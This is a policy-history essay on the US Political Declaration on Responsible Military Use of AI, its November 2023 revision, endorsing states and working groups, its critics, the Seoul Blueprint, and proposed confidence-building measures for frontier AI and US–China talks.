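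Officials gave the same account. In March 2023, the State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense in written answers that the Declaration "builds on existing U.S. Defense Department policy and practice" and that the United States had committed itself to every practice in it. Horowitz described it in 2024 as part of a "through line" running from Pentagon policy into foreign policy. Officials have an obvious reason to stress continuity, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the Declaration's wording with the Pentagon's policies.

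This explains the declaration's content better than the decision to publish it, since a country does not need an international declaration to follow its own rules. The State Department's answers contrast American openness with the "opaque policies of Russia and China", which suggests one further motive. The summit also gave Washington an audience and a date for the announcement.

Another explanation is that Washington wanted an alternative to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing those weapons for years in a UN group of experts in Geneva, which decides by consensus. A clear majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and some others did not. On the day of the launch, Shannon Bugos wrote in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that those talks had motivated the Declaration.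 A week later, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. When asked about their call, the State Department said it was "not the right time" because governments still disagreed about which weapons they meant and what the problem was.

American opposition to a treaty is therefore well documented and helps to explain why the Declaration is not binding, but it doesn't establish that Washington published the Declaration to head off a treaty. Bugos gave no internal evidence for that motive, and the State Department called the Declaration "complementary to, but independent of" the Geneva talks. The United States and five allies had already proposed an alternative to a treaty at those talks in March 2022, a set of non-binding principles on autonomous weapons. The Declaration also covered much more than weapons, which would be odd if its only purpose were to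 block a weapons treaty. Heading off a treaty could still have been one of Washington's aims, and it would be unlikely to admit this.

The case for think-tank influence depends mostly on Horowitz. He proposed a non-binding statement of principles, then took charge of a relevant Pentagon office, and ten months later the government published such a statement. The office gave him a plausible way to influence the text, which most policy-paper authors lack. CNAS had also suggested that like-minded countries could start without the major rivals.

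But similarity is weak evidence when the same text would probably have appeared without him. The clauses taken from the 2020 principles can't have originated in his first article on confidence-building measures for military AI, because the article came out after the principles, in autumn 2020. American diplomats had also recommended a non-binding code of conduct in the Geneva talks in 2021, before he joined the Pentagon. They might have read the CNAS report, which was already out, but there is no evidence that they did. The phrase he shared with Jenkins suggests that the two departments used the same vocabulary, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the practices.

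Outside influence is most plausible for the nuclear clause. The National Security Commission on AI, urged by arms control experts, recommended a public pledge sixteen months before the three governments wrote theirs. But the governments described human control as long-standing policy. If the experts had an effect, it was probably through the 2022 documents, before anyone drafted the Declaration.

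The best evidence of influence would be a measure that only the think tanks had proposed and that then appeared in the Declaration. The obvious candidates are the incidents agreement, the markings and the closed areas, but the State Department included none of them. Their absence doesn't show that Horowitz lacked influence, since he may have helped persuade colleagues that a declaration was worth making, or argued for these measures and lost. Drafts or the recollections of those involved could settle this. Steene and Jenks credit many people in the two departments, as well as allies and partners, without naming them. Horowitz called the Declaration a collaboration across the government. In 2026, more than a year after leaving the Pentagon, he was still recommending an incidents agreement.

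## The revised Declaration and its supporters, 2023 to 2024

For more than eight months after the launch in The Hague, the United States was the only country that publicly supported the Declaration. A State Department official said in August 2023 that the Declaration would be a "launch pad" for dialogue among endorsing states, but Washington had not announced any other endorsing states by the end of October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, announced that 31 other countries had joined. They had endorsed a revised text, and Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, attribute the revision to the shortage of supporters.

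### Twelve practices become ten measures

The table compares the two versions. The February wording comes from Inside Unmanned Systems and the November wording from Steene and Jenks, who reprint the text with their commentary.

| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" to ensure that military AI is used "only" in line with the law | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
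| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence AI | "All" is gone; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles | Adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Care | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
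| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Auditing | Methods, data and documents that are auditable | The same, but transparent to and auditable by a state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | Staff understand a system's limits | The same, and they guard against automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit uses, and a design to match | No change |
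| Testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Almost no change |
| Safeguards | Systems can detect unintended consequences and shut down | "Appropriate safeguards", with those abilities as examples |
| Further talks | One of the practices, and includes exports | In a separate list of commitments, without exports |

The revision reduced the Declaration's twelve practices to ten. The drafters cut the nuclear clause and moved the promise of further talks to a list of commitments at the end. They kept the other ten practices, most of them with new wording. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, writes that the revision "consolidates" the twelve into ten, but the drafters did not merge any.

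Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considers every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. That is fair for the new mention of automation bias, which addresses the problem of the Patriot crews more directly than the February text did, but too generous for some of the other changes.

The November text drops February's already loose phrase about human judgment from the clause on care. Human judgment now appears only in the training measure, under which staff should know enough to make "context-informed judgments" about using a system. The safeguards clause also became weaker. In February, militaries were supposed to build systems that could shut down if they behaved in unintended ways, but in November this became one example of a suitable safeguard. The change makes sense for payroll software, but it also leaves a state free to decide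 that an armed drone doesn't need to be able to shut down.

Depp thinks the auditing clause became stronger because it now requires transparency as well. It did become stronger for a military's own inspectors, but Steene and Jenks explain that the clause does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to audit a system.

The endorsing states still commit themselves to "continued discussions", although Depp also writes that the new text abandoned the promise to keep talking. The new text did drop the reference to exports. This was a real loss, judging by a worry that Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, described in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). He did not want countries to buy AI applications and then use them in ways their designers had never intended. The exporter would be well placed to warn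 them.

The revision added one commitment that matters for confidence-building. Endorsing states will "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". The February practices called for states to publish only their principles. A foreign government could learn more about what its rivals actually do from information about implementation. Each state decides how much information is appropriate, though, and the text sets no date or format for releasing it.

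### The missing nuclear clause

The Washington Examiner had treated the clause on human control over nuclear weapons as the main news of the February launch. The drafters removed it from the November text and did not publicly explain why. Even Steene's commentary with Jenks, which goes through that text paragraph by paragraph, does not mention the omission.

The usual explanation comes from Depp, an outside analyst, who writes that many of the endorsing states were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. He does not name his source. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason, but they cite Depp.

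This account is plausible. Of the 46 states on the list in mid-November, only the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and Ireland, Malta and San Marino had joined the treaty that bans them. The clause was also an odd commitment to ask of most governments, since they will never control a nuclear launch.

Depp expected the omission to make little difference to American policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already required human control. Washington lost a document in which China or Russia might one day have accepted that principle, but it lost no existing promise, because no other nuclear power had publicly endorsed the February text. Kahn suggested a separate commitment by the nuclear powers, which she thought could be an "easy win". Depp proposed working through the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and expected Russia to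 resist.

American diplomats did raise the issue there. In May 2024 Dean recalled the promise the United States had made jointly with Britain and France, and said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

### Who endorsed it

Published counts of the endorsing states differ slightly, partly because some include the United States and some don't. Steene and Jenks give 32 for 1 November 2023, including the United States. In the middle of that month the State Department listed 45 partners, or 46 states with the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon article (Vergun, 2023), put the total at 47 on 22 November. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. The total was 54 by the time the endorsing states met in March, and 58 at the end of December 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun. That was the last official count before Washington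 suspended its work on the Declaration.

Twenty-two states joined in the first four and a half months, and only four in the nine months after that. The governments that were easy to persuade had probably already joined.

Depp noted in March 2024 that more than half of the supporters were European, but they also included Japan, Singapore, Bahrain, Libya, Malawi and the Dominican Republic. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the list was not the "usual suspects" of NATO allies. Norway, a NATO ally, had not signed by then. Neither had the Philippines, where Depp thought the United States might want to base autonomous systems.

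Breaking Defense named Ukraine among the endorsing states in March 2024, although it does not appear on the State Department's list of November 2023. China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea did not endorse the Declaration, so no endorsing state was a likely opponent of the United States in a war. This is a serious gap in a measure that is supposed to prevent accidental wars between rivals.

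China did not endorse the Declaration, but it had joined the Call to Action in The Hague, and it signed the Bletchley summit's declaration in the same month that Harris announced the Declaration's first supporters. It had set out its own position on military AI in a paper submitted to UN weapons talks in December 2021. In it, China asked countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage. The first two requests are close to the Declaration. The third is plainly aimed at the United States, whose Declaration puts no limit on seeking an advantage and preserves each state's freedom to develop military AI.

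The State Department's public criticism of Chinese secrecy can't have helped either. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, met her Chinese counterpart on 6 November 2023, five days after Harris's announcement. In an April 2024 interview, published in Arms Control Today as *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, she described a "fundamental disagreement over basic concepts". Washington regards transparency as stabilising, and she wanted China to explain its nuclear build-up. Dean said the Declaration remained open to contributions from any country, including China.

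Russia clarified its objections to this kind of text in a December 2024 statement to the UN. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, it called human control over AI-enabled weapons an important constraint but opposed putting words such as "reliability" and "traceability" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Two of the Pentagon's five AI principles are "reliable" and "traceable", so Russia was rejecting much of the vocabulary the United States had based the Declaration on.

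**India and Israel.** Neither government's reasons for staying out of the Declaration are clear. Both had also stayed out of the Call to Action, eight months before the war in Gaza began, so Israel's use of AI to select targets in that war may not explain its absence.

### The March 2024 plenary

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, in a closed meeting at the University of Maryland. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended. Forty-six of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to GovConExec. The delegates were military officers and civilians, some from science and technology agencies.

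They set up three working groups for the following year. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) names the five countries in charge, and Palayer and Bruun describe the tasks:

- assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, dealt with defined uses, testing, safeguards against errors and the ability of humans to override a system;
- accountability, under Canada and Portugal, dealt with training and with documentation that a military can audit;
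- oversight, under Austria, dealt with legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Together the groups covered eight of the ten measures. They were supposed to arrange technical exchanges, share good practice and develop technical standards. Common standards were one of the CNAS proposals missing from the February text, so the groups could revive the idea, though only among states that were mostly friendly to each other.

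It is much harder to find out what the groups did. The endorsing states presented their work at a UN side event in October 2024 and planned to meet again in 2025 to discuss guidelines. Palayer and Bruun, who cover all of 2024, report the groups' tasks but no finished standard or guideline. The meetings were closed, so the groups may have done useful work in private, but that work could not have reassured a rival government much.

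No endorsing state has publicly credited the Declaration with a change in its military rules. The United States and several of its allies had little to change, since their own principles already matched the text. Depp had warned that talking only to those who already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". The Declaration was most likely to have an effect in countries that had no policy on military AI. A State Department official argued that even the invitation had helped, because each government had to work out whom to send and which agencies should be involved. That is plausible, but it is a modest result.

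### Criticisms and the American replies

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots attacked the Declaration from the start. One of its officials called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of trying to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and require such control over all others. The Declaration bans nothing and is not legally binding.

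Stewart replied that the two approaches were compatible. She said that the United States supported the UN talks on autonomous weapons and that Austria, which was pressing for binding rules, had agreed to chair one of the Declaration's working groups. Asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement, she answered, "Eventually, yes, if we can come to a consensus on the best path forward." She favored waiting because, she said, governments had no agreed definition of AI and a treaty might be out of date within a week.

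Austria's role does suggest that a government could support both. The argument about speed is weaker, because her own example of states updating the lists of substances in the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a binding treaty can adapt to new technology. Her point about definitions is stronger, since the UN group had failed to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons after more than a decade. But Palayer and Bruun report that most states in the group thought a working description was enough to start from, and that most supported the same one.

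Some legal scholars worried that the Declaration might make existing law look optional. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, thought the February text described appropriate behaviour accurately. But in an email quoted in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), he expressed concern that states might treat legal duties as merely political because they appeared in a list of voluntary best practices. The November text partly addresses this by stating in its opening paragraph that all military use of AI "must" comply with international law, where the February version mentioned only armed conflict. The measure on legal reviews still uses "should", although Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration does not change existing obligations.

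Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, thought that the safeguards clause might become binding even though the Declaration is not. In the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), he pointed out that the clause applies whenever a system shows "unintended behavior", which is broader than breaking the law. He saw two ways it could become binding. A public statement can bind a state if the state clearly means it to, as the International Court of Justice held about France's announcement that it would end its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Customary law could also form if many states installed such safeguards and came to regard them as a legal duty, and it would bind China and Russia too unless they objected.

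The first route seems unavailable, because the Declaration's sponsors insisted that it creates no obligations. The second would need widespread and uniform practice, which Nasu explains is difficult because a safeguard needs a trigger, and a suitable one is hard to choose. If a drone shuts down after a fixed time, it may already have been malfunctioning for hours. If it shuts down when it loses contact with its operators, it can't operate without a link, which is one of the main reasons for making it autonomous. "Unintended behavior" is a better trigger in principle, but engineers would have to define it in measurable terms.

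Neither version of the Declaration gives states a way to check what other states do. Kahn, who supports it and calls it the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI, wrote that states still had to find a way to measure progress. Stewart treated verification as a condition for a treaty, arguing that a legal promise is worth little if nobody can ensure compliance. Stewart's argument is a reason to begin with a voluntary text, but it does not make that text more reassuring.

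Human control is the central issue for the campaigners. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told a UN committee in October that Israel's reported use of AI tools in Gaza had eroded meaningful human control and reduced people to data points. Arms Control Today had raised a similar concern with Stewart in April, citing reports that Israeli officers barely checked the targets suggested by a system called Lavender. The magazine asked whether the Declaration was meant to prevent this. Stewart said she hoped countries would take steps to prevent automation bias, and that she could not discuss Lavender.

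The exchange shows how little the measure could do in Israel's case. Israel had not endorsed the Declaration, and endorsing it would have committed Israel to training its officers on automation bias but not to giving them a minimum amount of time to check a target. Dean was not much more forthcoming in May. When a journalist asked him about human decisions in targeting generally, he answered with the American promise on nuclear weapons.

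The American case for leaving the human role open is that AI can help armies obey the law, for example by giving commanders better information about who is in a building. Nasu goes further and calls human control a "hollow notion" because diplomats can interpret it in so many ways. He would rather regulate a weapon's whole life, from design to use, which is close to what the Declaration attempts. But a military could follow all ten of the Declaration's measures and still approve targets faster than anyone could check them.

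### The Seoul Blueprint

The nuclear clause reappeared in September 2024 at the second REAIM summit, which South Korea hosted in Seoul with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. The summit produced a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding list of 20 points. One of them is that it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The same wording appeared in the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, and in the clause that was cut from the Declaration ten months before the summit.

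About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint immediately, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), while Palayer and Bruun put the total at 63. That is more states than ever endorsed the Declaration. Depp's explanation for the missing clause, that governments feared legitimising nuclear weapons, is therefore a little puzzling, because so many accepted the same words in 2024. The Blueprint may have been easier to accept because it also warns against using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction and was not an American text. Pakistan, which never endorsed the Declaration, also adopted the Blueprint with its nuclear language.

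The Blueprint was broader than the Declaration in other ways. It mentioned AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* shows that the Blueprint also encouraged trust and confidence building and further talks on testing. But the Blueprint did not set up a channel between rivals or rules for encounters between their machines.

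The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia complained that the terms were unclear and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. The resolution, which has by far the most support of these documents, repeats much of the Blueprint but omits its language on weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons.

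China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but declined to adopt the Blueprint. Russia was again not invited. News reports described China's decision as a refusal to promise human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. The Blueprint's wording on nuclear weapons is broader than the two presidents' statement because it also covers actions that inform the decision. China may have objected to that broader promise, or it may have preferred to make the narrower one directly to Washington.

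## Confidence-building measures in frontier-AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

Xi's statement with Biden came out of a separate line of diplomacy, mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Analysts of military AI had tried early to introduce confidence-building measures to this field. In August 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the results of a workshop on such measures for foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and adapt to many tasks.

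*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) quotes Horowitz and Scharre on an incidents agreement and suggests that governments add the workshop's measures to commitments such as the Declaration. Two of its 23 named authors worked at CNAS, including Michael Depp, who criticised the Declaration in print that year. Two more worked at CSET, and others at Anthropic, Microsoft and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Lauren Kahn commented on a draft. Founders Pledge paid for the CNAS study of uncrewed systems and also supported the Berkeley lab.

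### Seven measures for foundation models

| Measure | What it would mean for foundation models | Closest military proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Rival governments ask each other whether a person or an AI system caused an incident | Hotline for incidents between autonomous systems |
| Incident sharing | Developers and governments report failures and misuse to a common database | Autonomous incidents agreement |
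| System cards | A developer publishes a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Publishing test procedures |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Labels or hidden patterns show that AI made or edited something | Marking systems to show their autonomy |
| Joint red-teaming | People from several organisations try to make a model do harm | Joint civilian research on AI safety |
| Table-top exercises | Experts or officials play through an imaginary crisis | Track II dialogue |
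| Shared datasets and evaluations | Labs test their models on the same material | Common testing standards |

Shoker and colleagues themselves link hotlines and incident sharing to earlier practice. The other measures only resemble earlier ones, and some have a different origin. For example, machine-learning researchers proposed "model cards", the forerunner of system cards, in 2019 to document software for its users.

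The workshop supported its case for hotlines with the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after its Aegis combat system misidentified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. AI will make it even harder to tell afterwards whether a person or a machine made the mistake, and a hotline would let the other government ask. The example fits only loosely, because the communication failure was between two ships of the same navy. Participants also knew that a government may not answer a hotline call, as happened with China during the balloon incident in February 2023. A newer concern was that, with three major military powers, one might exploit a crisis call between the other two.

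Incident sharing changed the most in the move from drones to foundation models. Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet. The workshop turned this into a reporting system like those airlines and hospitals use, where operators report near misses so that others can avoid them. Participants could not settle what counts as an incident. Someone might discover that a model can help design a toxic agent, or use an ordinary model to send millions of fake messages, and databases for these two kinds of incident would look quite different. Participants were also unsure why a company would report anything, or how it could do so without exposing trade secrets and users' data. One suggestion was an independent body modelled on the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks.

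System cards go further on openness than CNAS had proposed. The CNAS proposal covered only general testing procedures, whereas a system card describes a particular system and its weaknesses. Cards are hard to check because they often describe a model as it was before the developer's final safety training. The public can use only the finished version, so an outsider who repeats the tests may get different results. Shoker and colleagues point out that this problem matters more between rival states, which have reasons to exaggerate or understate what a model can do.

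Watermarks, like painted markings on drones, can be removed or misused. A text watermark steers a model towards unlikely word choices in a pattern that software can detect, and paraphrasing the text can remove it. Compressing a picture can destroy some image watermarks. In a crisis, a government could also add a watermark to a real recording of its general giving an order and then dismiss the recording as a fake. Some states like technologies that are hard to trace because they allow this kind of denial. Workshop participants still thought that a state could usefully promise, even if no other state did, to label AI-generated material in its diplomacy.

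The measures for joint work were the least controversial and the least tested between rivals. The workshop modelled them on a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 and on NATO's annual cyber exercise, Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 people from 32 countries in 2022. Those countries were already willing to work together. Shoker and colleagues admit that even a simulation is hard to organise where trust is low.

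Shared evaluations may be the best answer to the old objection that cooperation makes a rival's weapons safer. Labs could pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, for instance about chemical weapons. Getting a Chinese model to refuse questions about nerve agents would not make it better at flying a drone. The workshop argued more generally that safety research and performance research are separate enough to share one without the other, though this is less convincing for reliability, a kind of safety that armies also want. American export rules are a further legal obstacle because they restrict some weapons-related information even when the purpose is to test a model's refusals, so many labs stick to material outside the rules.

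None of the listed measures would limit what a lab may build or an army may deploy, and only the labelling of AI content comes close to a rule of conduct. The workshop also left out cyber risks because the subject already had its own forums.

### When companies hold the information

The American government does not own the AI models that worry other states, whereas in 1972 the two navies owned the ships, employed the captains and kept the logs. It also may not know what the models can do. Workshop participants thought diplomats would struggle to reassure another country if they did not know what AI capabilities existed in their own country.

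President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs to the government. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024), who manages a fund at Founders Pledge, proposed building on this rule by having Washington and Beijing notify each other of major training runs, much as the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents required notice of some missile launches. Without a domestic reporting rule, a government would have no reliable information to put in these notices. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

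Four people from the workshop's two host organisations published *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024, the week the Declaration's endorsing states first met. They wanted frontier labs and academics to take part in confidence-building, and they wanted test results to replace the troop and missile data that governments exchanged in the Cold War. They also argued, as earlier proposals had not, that a government blaming an incident on a malfunction is easier to believe if the developer had already disclosed the flaw that caused it.

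Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone fires on a foreign ship and the victim's government at first sees a 20 per cent chance that someone ordered it. If 40 per cent of accidents would match a flaw published on the system's card, but only 10 per cent of ordered attacks would, then by Bayes' rule a match lowers the chance of an order to about 6 per cent. But a government planning an attack can read the card too. If it stages the attack to look like the known fault, ordered attacks will match as often as accidents do, and the estimate will stay at 20 per cent.

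The same article suggested that endorsing states exchange results from the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. The institutes were small and had other priorities. The US Senate was considering $10 million for the American institute, and Britain had given its own £100 million. The British institute's work on misuse covered only non-state groups.

The distinction between civilian and military models was also becoming less clear. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but later lifted the bans, and that smaller states could now license such models for their armed forces. A foreign government learns very little about an army's plans from its purchase of a general-purpose model, because the same model can write supply orders or pick targets.

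The host's interests may have influenced the workshop's list. Leading labs were already taking, or had just promised to take, most of the measures that a lab could carry out alone, and Shoker and colleagues say that some were under development as consumer protections. That makes the measures easier to adopt, but it also means that calling them confidence-building measures committed the labs to little that was new.

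### Two texts on the same day

On 1 November 2023, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) covered both AI safety and military AI, announcing a new US AI Safety Institute and reporting that 31 governments had joined the Declaration.

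Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Only eleven of the 28 had endorsed the military Declaration by that day. The other seventeen included China, India and Israel, as well as the Netherlands and South Korea, which had organised the summit in The Hague.

China could easily agree to the Bletchley text, which does not mention military use. The text focuses on deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepts that countries may take different approaches. Fewer countries joined when the subject was narrower. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the EU, together with AI companies, issued a statement on safety testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not join. All of the ten except South Korea had endorsed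 the military Declaration. The same ten and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Chinese officials, academics and companies attended that summit in person.

The Seoul summit also produced the most precise promises of the period, all from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reprints. Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework that set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

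The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 were far from being a confidence-building measure between rival states. Companies may withhold sensitive details from the public, but they should share them with "trusted actors", including their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Zhipu could keep this promise by informing the Chinese government, and OpenAI by informing the US government. Neither government would learn more about the other country's companies than the public knew.

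Ten countries and the EU had also agreed in Seoul to work together on the science of AI safety, and their safety institutes formed a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. The French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit called it an "action" summit and devoted it largely to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

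| Agreement | Form | Participants | Most specific promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Declaration | Non-binding text for states | 58 states by the end of 2024, without China | Ten measures for military AI, including testing throughout a system's life | One plenary, three working groups, no public results |
| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding text for states | 28 countries and the EU, with China | Cooperation on identifying risks | Further summits |
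| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary promises by companies | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework by February 2025 | 12 of the 20 had published by December 2025 |
| Network of safety institutes | Cooperation between public bodies | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Joint tests of models | Regular meetings |
| Paris statement | Non-binding text for states | About 60 countries, with China but without the US and Britain | General principles | A further summit in India |

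The figure of 12 out of 20 comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The result looks poor because the deadline had passed ten months earlier, although four of the companies had joined only days before it. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the Declaration, because its endorsing states promised to release "appropriate" information without setting a deadline.

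Access to the models was harder to get. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Borrowing or habit

The similarities between the summit agreements and the Declaration are weak evidence that the Declaration's approach spread to civilian AI. The summit agreements are all voluntary, most rely on openness, and nearly all ended with a plan to meet again, but governments write non-binding statements and arrange further meetings on almost every subject, and they need no Cold War precedent to do so. The Bletchley text welcomes "common principles and codes of conduct" in passing, but it does not use the term "confidence-building measure"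 or refer to the Declaration. One American administration supported both texts and announced its plans for both together, which may mean that its officials thought about the two in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that they copied one from the other.

The Seoul commitments look like a better case, because at least four of the workshop's seven ideas appear in them. The companies promised red-teaming, work towards sharing information, ways of telling users when AI made a picture or recording, and public reports on what their models can and cannot do. But the workshop and the commitments share an earlier source. Leading American developers had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023, and the workshop's proceedings cite them. The Seoul thresholds also came from the industry. In its press release, the UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done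 so already", so some evidently had.

The remaining sources, the workshop and proposals such as Ruhl's, name the Cold War agreements they draw on, so they are good evidence that analysts applied the idea of confidence-building measures to frontier AI. The best evidence that governments did the same would be an agreement on frontier AI between rivals, and in this period only the United States and China were in a position to make one.

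### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) notes that the two governments described the agreement differently. The White House specified talks on the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI beside subjects such as drug control. Sheehan advised Washington to compare how each country regulated its developers before pursuing formal agreements, since domestic rules were likely to matter more than any agreement the two could sign.

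The presidents also restored several military channels that Beijing had suspended in August 2022. Isaac Kardon thought these would reduce only a small part of the risk. Reopening them let Beijing present the end of its own suspension as a concession, and he called it a "heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would answer in a crisis.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies that deal with technology, industry and the internet. Neither side listed its defence ministry. That suited a discussion of civilian models, but the talks did not include the people who would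 have to use an incident channel at sea.

Before the Geneva talks, a US official said that they were not about technical cooperation of any kind and that controls on technology exports were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those controls were one of China's main grievances. Afterwards, the US government reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, China sternly protested American restrictions and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Both sides found the talks constructive, but they announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

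Three weeks later, Ruhl argued for an AI hotline that would cover civilian models as well as weapons. In his weapons example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In his civilian example, China learns that a third country's most advanced model is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into the systems that run critical infrastructure. The two powers might then have only minutes to act. Military proposals had no equivalent to the civilian case, in which both governments are potential victims. They would have a stronger reason to be honest with each other than if they were arguing over whose drone fired first, although both might lack the facts.

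The United States and China already had a leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, and a military telephone link from 2008. Ruhl thought they could use these lines to discuss AI without building anything new. His best evidence that such lines help came from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack and General Milley reportedly used the military link to reassure his counterpart.

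### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to make AI systems safer and address their risks. They also agreed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and wanted countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

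The two governments issued no joint document, and China published two differing accounts on 17 November. The longer one, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but mentions neither the risks of AI systems nor military AI. A spokesperson's overview, dated about three and a half hours later, includes all three points in nearly the American wording. Beijing therefore publicly committed itself to everything Washington announced, but only the nuclear sentence appears in all three accounts.

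That sentence covers less than the headlines suggested. It does not mention AI, so it applies equally to older automatic triggers. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not early warning, advice to leaders, a decision to stop a nuclear war, or uncrewed bombers and submarines. Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it, would probably have complied, because duty officers would have made the final decision. The United States had already made a broader commitment of its own in 2022.

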